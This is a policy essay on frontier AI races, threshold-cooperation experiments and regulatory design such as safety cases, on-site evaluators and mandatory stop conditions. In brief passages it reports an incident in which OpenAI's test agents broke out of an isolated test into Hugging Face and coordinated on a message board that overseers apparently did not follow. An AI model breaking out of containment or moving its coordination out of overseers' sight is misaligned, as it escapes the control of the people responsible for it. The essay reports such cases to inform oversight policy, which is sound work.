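*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that both know where safe development ends. While the more advanced firm is beyond that point, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low enough, the firms race past the boundary even though they can see it. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold back without a regulator. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible, because each firm will do what it expects the other to do.

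In this middle range, both firms would do better if both held back, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leading firm slows to the pace of safety progress until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause, and governments could reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might knowingly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. The paper adds that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so one developer could see another's honest judgement as a broken promise.

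### Known and uncertain thresholds in the laboratory

Economists have tested how groups behave when they share a dangerous threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. The chips stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, but the students weren't told this. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but the pledges weren't binding.

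When the students knew that their group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. But when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss, and 16 bought too few chips to have any chance. Among groups that knew the size of the loss, those with the uncertain threshold pledged slightly more chips than those with the exact one, but bought an average of only 77, compared with 151.

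In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied how uncertain the threshold was, with ten groups of ten students for each range of uncertainty.

| Where the threshold could lie (chips) | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
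| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 range still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was 140 to 160 or wider, every group suffered the loss. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match those in the 2012 paper, so both papers probably include the same groups for those two conditions.

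Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp change between the second and third rows. Suppose the other students have bought enough to bring the group into the uncertain range. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more €1 chip cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth. This is worth €1.50 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, so the chip is a good buy. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75 + €0.05 = €0.80. The change comes at a width of

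15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips.

This corresponds to the 20 steps in the developer's case, where the loss of 100 is divided by the gain of 5.

On the narrow side of this line, the students play a coordination game, in which each wants to contribute as long as the others do. On the wide side, they play a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does better by keeping their money whatever the others do, although all would gain if everyone contributed. Barrett, who worked out the underlying theory, writes that when avoiding the threshold is valuable enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe."

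Applying these results to AI is an inference, because nobody in the experiments developed anything or competed for a market. The students were all in the same position, and none of them gained by being ahead of the others. A frontier developer that holds back could lose its lead as well as money, which makes cooperation harder. But frontier developers are few and deal with each other repeatedly, which may make cooperation easier.

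If the results do carry over, better tests may not bring gradual benefits. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 made students more likely to keep their pledges, but no group avoided catastrophe. METR's range of 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview looks closer to the ranges at the bottom of the table than to those at the top, though hours and chips are not comparable units. Barrett and Dannenberg also caution that early-warning signals of a climate threshold may fail, raise false alarms or arrive when few options remain.

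The finding about the size of the loss is more encouraging, because it suggests that developers may not have to agree on exactly how bad a disaster would be before they can cooperate. But every loss in the experiment's range was big enough to be worth avoiding, so the finding doesn't cover a developer that thinks there is no danger at all.

### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added the competition that the climate experiments lacked. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player in front won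 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied.

A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Players could see their accumulated risk and their rival's choices and position in every round.

The main analysis covered 338 people. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The difference between 64% and 56% may partly reflect who took part, because the 10% version was added later and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

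The players had a good reason to take some risk even when they could see it. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe will tie with 59 points each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player will win the race with a 10% risk of a setback (90% × 1/9) and can expect about 99 points. The game had no point at which one more Unsafe choice suddenly stopped being worth the risk, so it tests whether people avoid a risk they can see, but not whether they stop at a clear boundary.

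Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. Most clearly, players tended to copy their rivals. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times higher if the rival had just done so and the player had not. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often. After a round where both had played Safe, the odds rose by about a third for each step a player was behind.

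This lagging effect gives the paper its title, but the evidence for it is weak. It was barely statistically significant, and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The pattern reversed slightly after a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe. The response to a rival's behaviour is better supported, though it too comes from an exploratory analysis and may not be causal. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical model of competing states, suggests why lagging might matter in some races and not in others. In the model, whether a laggard uses a risky technology before catching up depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is.

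Players in this experiment also risked only their own winnings, so they had more reason to be careful than a developer whose disaster would mostly hurt other people.

### Seeing the risk and seeing the race

A company that publishes its test results shows the public how close it is to a limit, but also shows its rivals how far it has got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes how knowing about each other's progress can make competitors more reckless.

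In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level. The teams' enmity, *e*, varies between runs of the model. At 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

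Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could win by cutting its own to just under 0.5, and it would rather do that than lose. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its safety to 0.3, because the other team then can't get ahead even with a safety level of zero. The chance of disaster is then 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could choose complete safety. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

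The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race between two teams. The middle column is for bitter rivals in a race that depends mostly on capability, and the right-hand column is for less hostile rivals who can gain a lot by cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | Chance of disaster (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
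| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance about capabilities is safest in both cases, but learning a rival's capability raises the danger in one and lowers it in the other. Teams in every row know exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, and the rows differ only in how much teams know about the race. The model therefore does not test the effect of making risk visible, and its results do not imply that developers should avoid measuring their risks.

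Later models give more favorable results for openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck and finds that public knowledge of capabilities is then less dangerous than private knowledge, except when small leads are very likely to decide the race. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart and take more safety risks when they learn that they are close, but the first effect usually outweighs the second.

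Secrecy also makes it harder to catch anyone who breaks an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep their internal models hidden until deployment. The longer a model stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can hinder trust.

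Frontier developers already learn a good deal about each other's progress from products and published benchmarks, so hiding safety results would mainly conceal how risky their systems are. If a detailed result would help a rival, an outside evaluator could show it to the company's board and the regulator, and tell competitors only whether the company is within an agreed limit.

### Awareness, assurance and penalties

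In Rasmussen's terms, a visible boundary provides awareness but not commitment, and awareness is sometimes enough to restrain developers. Knowing where the limit is reduces the chance that a lone developer crosses it from 60% to zero, if that developer would bear the loss itself. Several developers can use a known limit to agree on where to stop and to recognise when one of them has gone too far. Most of the Magdeburg groups with an exact threshold succeeded with only unenforced pledges.

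A developer's commitment to staying within a risk boundary depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Seeing the boundary more clearly won't make the developer count losses that fall on other people or trust a rival that is racing ahead. Those problems require enforcement, or at least reliable assurance about what other developers will do.

Enforcement can also help when nobody knows exactly where disaster begins, because a regulator can still set an exact legal limit. In the example with 50 steps, the regulator could set the limit at the start of the uncertain zone. The developer expects to gain 46.5 by entering, so any larger penalty will keep it out if it is certain to be caught. If it has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed 93. The $1 million that Illinois can seek for a first violation of its frontier AI law is probably too little to change a leading developer's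 decision about a major release.

Trade restrictions can serve as penalties instead of fines. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. When losing trade outweighed the benefit of letting others do the work, each country wanted to join as long as enough others did. Rewards can work similarly. *The IAEA Solution* describes pacts in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side would lose something by breaking it.

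Gan estimates how much more a rule for every company could achieve than one company's restraint. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its scenario, which is illustrative and not a forecast, three labs race through this period in 18 months even though they know the danger, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power labs may devote to research lengthens the period to 69 months and reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the benefit is much smaller.

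Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed and no penalties. The accord's audits could reduce the risk by improving safety work, but each lab would still gain as much as before from speeding up.

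## Rules built around a boundary

A regulator that wants to enforce a boundary can write it as a specific rule, such as "run this test on every model before release", or as a broad principle, such as "keep risk at an acceptable level". In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat these as two ends of a spectrum and recommend choosing a suitable point for each requirement. Specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, and they make it clearer to developers what to do and whether they have complied. But they can go out of date quickly, adapt less well to new situations, and encourage box-ticking.

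### Making firms plan for their own risks

Governments can also use management-based regulation, which requires each firm to identify its own risks and plan how to control them. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compare this approach with technology-based rules, which prescribe equipment or steps, and performance-based rules, which set a result to achieve. They argue that the best choice depends on how easily the government can measure the harm, how similar the firms are to each other, and how much they change over time.

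| | Firms are similar and change slowly | Firms differ or change fast |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is easy to measure | Technology or performance rule | Performance rule |
| Harm is hard to measure | Technology rule | Management-based regulation |

Frontier AI mostly belongs in the bottom right of the table. The developers are few and work in similar ways, but their methods change fast and nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. Some parts of the problem belong elsewhere. A regulator can count how often testers get past a filter, for example, and could set a maximum rate. Developers also face similar threats from thieves, so the regulator could require the same basic security measures from all of them.

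Food safety offers a close model for a rule built around a boundary. Since 1996, the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to find the points in production where they can control a hazard and to set a limit for each. A firm that cooks chicken might require 74°C at the centre of the meat. The firm must also decide how and how often to measure, and what to do if a batch fails. When one does, the firm must fix the cause and keep unsafe food off the market. These duties cover all four conditions for a visible boundary, but the firm chooses its own limits and does not need advance approval for its plan.

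Scientists know how heat kills bacteria, so temperature is a good guide to whether chicken is safe. Nobody understands nearly as well how an AI model's test scores relate to the chance of a major cyberattack, so a developer could follow the same procedure as the chicken firm and still set its limit in the wrong place.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for management-based regulation of AI, in which firms look for possible harms, test for them and keep monitoring, while regulators and outside auditors check the work. For riskier systems, a regulator might have to approve the firm's plan. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which are useful only if the regulator knows where the road goes, and management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore while its walker can still pull it back. In one example, a ban on using race as a variable would not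 stop a model from discriminating by postcode, and it might prevent the developer from finding the problem.

The comparison with a leash works best if the person holding the leash wants to restrain the dog. A developer racing against a rival may prefer looser limits on its AI, so somebody else has to decide how loose those limits can be.

### A test on toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals, which required factories to review their production and plan how to reduce the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested the laws' effect using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants covered by the laws reduced their total releases more than other plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector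 Environmental Performance*, report from Bennear's related work that the covered plants' reductions were nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) greater than those of comparable plants.

This is encouraging partly because some of the laws required so little. Massachusetts required firms to write a plan and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but not to follow it or make it public. Planning may have helped by making managers look for savings they would not otherwise have spent time on. For example, wasting less solvent reduces both a factory's pollution and the amount of solvent it has to buy.

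The result has limits even for factories. States chose whether to adopt the laws, so the comparison is weaker than the one in California, where workplaces were chosen for inspection at random. A total in pounds also counts a pound of a mild chemical the same as a pound of a highly poisonous one. But *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also compares states that adopted pollution prevention programmes at different times, found strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases.

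Coglianese and Nash found that management-based strategies more broadly had effects ranging from clearly positive to none. In one voluntary programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements came before the programme began. They doubt that such strategies are reliable enough to be society's main way of protecting the environment. Many experts at the conference they summarise thought the largest improvements need big investments or a different business strategy, which a duty to plan probably won't bring about.

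A duty to plan could lead a frontier AI developer to find a cheap filter it had overlooked, but it is much less likely to make the developer accept a pause that costs billions of dollars. If safety requires such a pause, the law also has to set a limit and enforce it.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" and have regulators and independent experts closely oversee how developers follow them. They also recommend that governments urgently build up regulators' expertise. As good practices emerge, regulators can turn them into specific rules. Regulation can also develop in the opposite order, as it did for American nuclear power, which began with concrete rules and moved toward principles later.

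The argument rests on seven assumptions, and events in 2025 and 2026 have affected them differently.

| Assumption | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Effect on the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change fast | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that its thresholds barely covered | Stronger |
| Many safety practices are still new | Companies improved their filters and monitoring, but capability tests became less informative | Weaker for filters and monitoring, stronger for tests |
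| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Anthropic built new classifiers and OpenAI extended its monitoring, though METR, an outside group, developed an important measure of ability | Slightly stronger |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Several companies weakened their pledges to pause, though OpenAI also held back a model for safety reasons | Stronger |
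| Regulators lack expertise and information | New laws gave them more information, but the EU's evaluation unit began enforcement with 36 people | Weaker on information, still true of expertise |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | New York City's regulator found one breach of its hiring law where state auditors found at least 17 potential ones | Weaker |
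| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | OpenAI released models during a dispute over its own framework and could afford costly pauses | Stronger for the largest companies |

OpenAI's experience supports caution about detailed rules. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company considered its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting it. If a legislature had copied that rulebook into law a year earlier, every developer might still have been following it after OpenAI had replaced it.

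Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the growing evidence of bad incentives could favour either approach. A company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may need rules, but it may also look for ways around them. Either way, someone outside the company has to watch it closely.

The assumption about regulators' judgement now looks the weakest. It is plausible that an expert can find a flaw in a safety argument without knowing how to fix it, but the expert also has to notice what the company left out. New York City's regulator had trouble with the much simpler task of checking whether employers had published a document. That was one city department supervising hiring software, so its difficulties prove little about a well-staffed AI regulator, but they do show that a regulator can have the legal power to judge without being able to do it.

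Legislators, notably in California, have so far adopted this approach's flexible principles faster than its oversight. Without capable overseers, developers working under principles largely regulate themselves. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong. Governments that don't hire enough experts should therefore rely more on rules that a small staff can check.

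### A safety case before training continues

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote in September that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Such rules would still need a way to make developers act on their test results, and one possibility is to require a safety case.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators could require this kind of structured argument before a developer deploys a new frontier system. A stricter law could require one before training continues, for instance each time a developer doubles the computing power it has used on a model.

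The earlier deadline would cover dangers that a release check misses, such as those from the research model in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) applies its risk assessments to models released outside the company, and only in some cases to those used internally.

A good safety case shows how the company gets from its test results to its conclusion. Suppose a developer makes these claims:

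1. The model failed our tests of dangerous cyber ability.
2. We tried hard enough to make it succeed.
3. It will not gain the missing ability before the next check.
4. Our laboratory can contain it until then.

A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. The third is especially hard to support because it concerns a more capable model that does not exist yet. The fourth would have needed much better evidence at OpenAI in July 2026.

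The developer writes the case, so it can choose favourable evidence or define the context narrowly, perhaps by leaving out tests run without safeguards. Its staff may also sincerely assume that the model is safe and look only for evidence that confirms it, as the people behind the Nimrod safety case did. A regulator could require the developer to pay an independent team to write the best case against continuing, and then read both cases.

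The regulator also needs the power to refuse and enough people to use it well. Suppose ten developers each submit a case every month and three reviewers spend four weeks on each case. That is 120 cases and 1,440 person-weeks a year, or about 33 full-time reviewers if each works 44 weeks. Quarterly cases would need only 11 reviewers, but a model could change a lot in three months. If a shortage of reviewers causes a backlog, the law must either let training continue without an answer or make developers wait.

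### Evaluators inside the company

Schuett and colleagues also suggest that some regulators could be based permanently in developers' offices. Outside reviewers usually see a company's conclusions, but an evaluator working on site may see how staff reached them. The evaluator could also notice things that never reach a written report, such as a strange test result, a disagreement among engineers or an alert that the night shift dismissed.

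Meat inspection shows the value and limits of this arrangement. American law requires inspectors to be present in meat plants, where they traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell. This helped them find visible problems but not most dangerous microbes, which is one reason the government added the duty to set limits and measure against them. An AI evaluator who works at a developer's office but has no access to test logs could miss dangers in much the same way.

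Access might not have been enough at OpenAI in July 2026 either. To raise the alarm, an evaluator would have had to know about the agents' message board, understand it and have someone to call.

Managers could hide problems from evaluators by holding important conversations elsewhere or by mixing evidence of the problems into routine data. Evaluators might also become too sympathetic to the company after years of working beside its staff, particularly if they hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but would require strict confidentiality because they would learn rivals' secrets.

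The law would have to give evaluators access to incident logs, test results and the staff who run the tests. It should also let them report directly to the regulator without the company's approval. But unless the regulator can order a halt, an evaluator who finds a serious danger has no way to make the company act on it.

### Mandatory stop conditions

A stop condition requires a developer to halt when a specified event happens. For example, a law could require a developer to stop any isolated test in which an AI agent reaches the internet. The rule gives no warning before the event, but the staff on duty do not have to estimate the risk or persuade a manager. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is a voluntary version. Applying the same rule to every developer would make stopping less of a competitive disadvantage for each, because its rivals would have to stop in the same circumstances.

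A company that must stop whenever it detects a breach has a reason to detect fewer breaches. It might make its alarms less sensitive or decide that a test was never supposed to be isolated. The law should therefore require companies to maintain a detection system as well as to stop when it detects a breach. Inspectors could stage a harmless breach without warning and see whether anyone responds. An alarm should lead to a penalty only if the company ignores it.

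The conditions for restarting matter just as much. OpenAI had paused its cyber tests for repairs just before the Hugging Face break-in, so a legal halt that ends as soon as the company feels ready would not have prevented the break-in. A rule could require an independent team to try to escape from the repaired system before tests resume.

Stop conditions work only for events that somebody has anticipated. They also suit training and testing better than released models, because suddenly switching off a model that hospitals rely on could hurt patients. For a released model, the required response might instead be to block the dangerous use or restrict access while investigators find out what happened.

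### Rewriting a documentation duty

A law might require that "the developer must document its assessment of catastrophic risk." A developer could comply by releasing a dangerous model and accurately documenting the danger a week later. The version below adds the four conditions for a visible boundary, using cyberattacks as the example and hypothetical numbers.

1. **Limit.** Before training, the developer sets a limit on the model's ability to attack well-protected networks, such as success on 20% of a secret set of tasks. The regulator can reject a limit it considers too high.
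2. **Measurement.** An independent tester measures this ability every month in a secure laboratory and reports a range that allows for error.
3. **Delivery.** The tester sends the result to the board and the regulator at least three days before the board's monthly decision on whether training may continue. The same deadline applies before any wider internal use or release.
4. **Response.** If the top of the range reaches 20%, the developer halts training and restricts access within 24 hours. It can resume when the regulator accepts a safety case.

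The developer still has to keep records, but producing them is no longer enough to comply. If the tester reports a range of 12% to 23%, the developer has to stop even if its best estimate is below the limit.

The new duty is less certain in law. A lawyer can quickly check whether a document exists, but may need months to argue about whether the tester tried hard enough or whether 20% was a reasonable limit. The regulator could reduce the uncertainty by approving a test method in advance and treating any developer that follows it as compliant. But this would give developers a reason to lobby for an easy method and to stop looking for dangers that method misses, which could bring back the box-ticking that the new wording was supposed to prevent.

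It also demands far more of the regulator. An official with a list can confirm that a company has filed an assessment, but judging the limit requires someone who understands cyberattacks, and judging the safety case requires someone who also understands how models behave under test. These people are scarce, and developers can usually pay them more. Companies will have more work too. One participant at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe guessed that the paperwork for an American rule on chemical accidents took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year.

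False alarms are easier to put in numbers. Suppose the law applies the same duty to four dangers, so that each developer takes 48 tests a year. If measurement error makes a harmless model reach the limit in 2% of tests, the chance of at least one needless halt in a year is

1 − 0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 62%.

The law could require a second test before a long halt. If the errors are independent, a harmless model would fail both tests only 0.04% of the time (0.02²), and the chance of a needless long halt would fall to about 2% a year. But if each test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time, such a model would fail both only 81% of the time. A short pause during the second test would limit the danger in the meantime, but it would not help with dangerous models that wrongly pass. If the two tests share a flaw, they would make the same mistake more often than this calculation suggests.

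These burdens seem justified for a few severe dangers at the small number of companies building the most capable models, but they would be hard to justify for every risk that an AI product might pose. Coglianese and Crum suggest asking what is the worst that could happen because of the AI. For a system that recommends films, it may be that customers cancel their subscriptions.

### Where plain rules work better

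Some safety practices are understood well enough for a regulator to require them directly. Schuett and colleagues, who generally favour starting with principles, think governments can already specify what information developers should report about their models. They also think requirements for reporting ordinary software flaws can be fairly specific, because existing programmes have worked out good practices. These include legally protecting people who report flaws, stating which flaws the company wants to hear about, and allowing publication after a set number of days to encourage the company to fix them quickly.

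Incident reporting is another good candidate for a plain rule. If the law requires a report "without undue delay", a company's lawyers may spend the first day debating what that means, which a 24-hour deadline would avoid. The first report can be short, with details to follow. Requiring a standard list of facts also lets a regulator compare incidents across companies and notice when two have had the same problem.

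A regulator can also require basic security measures, such as encrypting a model's weights, limiting who may copy them, and asking for a second proof of identity at login. These measures make theft harder even if the engineer who installs them considers them a chore. Box-ticking is a smaller danger when the required step itself provides most of the benefit, and an inspector can check the result without being an expert on AI risk.

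Specific rules can also be part of a broader duty to manage risk. Coglianese and Crum give the example of requiring a chatbot to provide crisis hotline information when a user asks for instructions on self-harm. The developer would still be responsible for finding dangers that no rule mentions. Regulators who can check the simple duties quickly will have more time for difficult judgements about where a boundary lies.

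Even a good security rule can become outdated as attackers find new methods. Legislators can reduce this problem by putting the general duty in the law and the technical details in a standard that experts must review every year. Developers would always have a definite list to follow, and the experts could update it without waiting for a new law.
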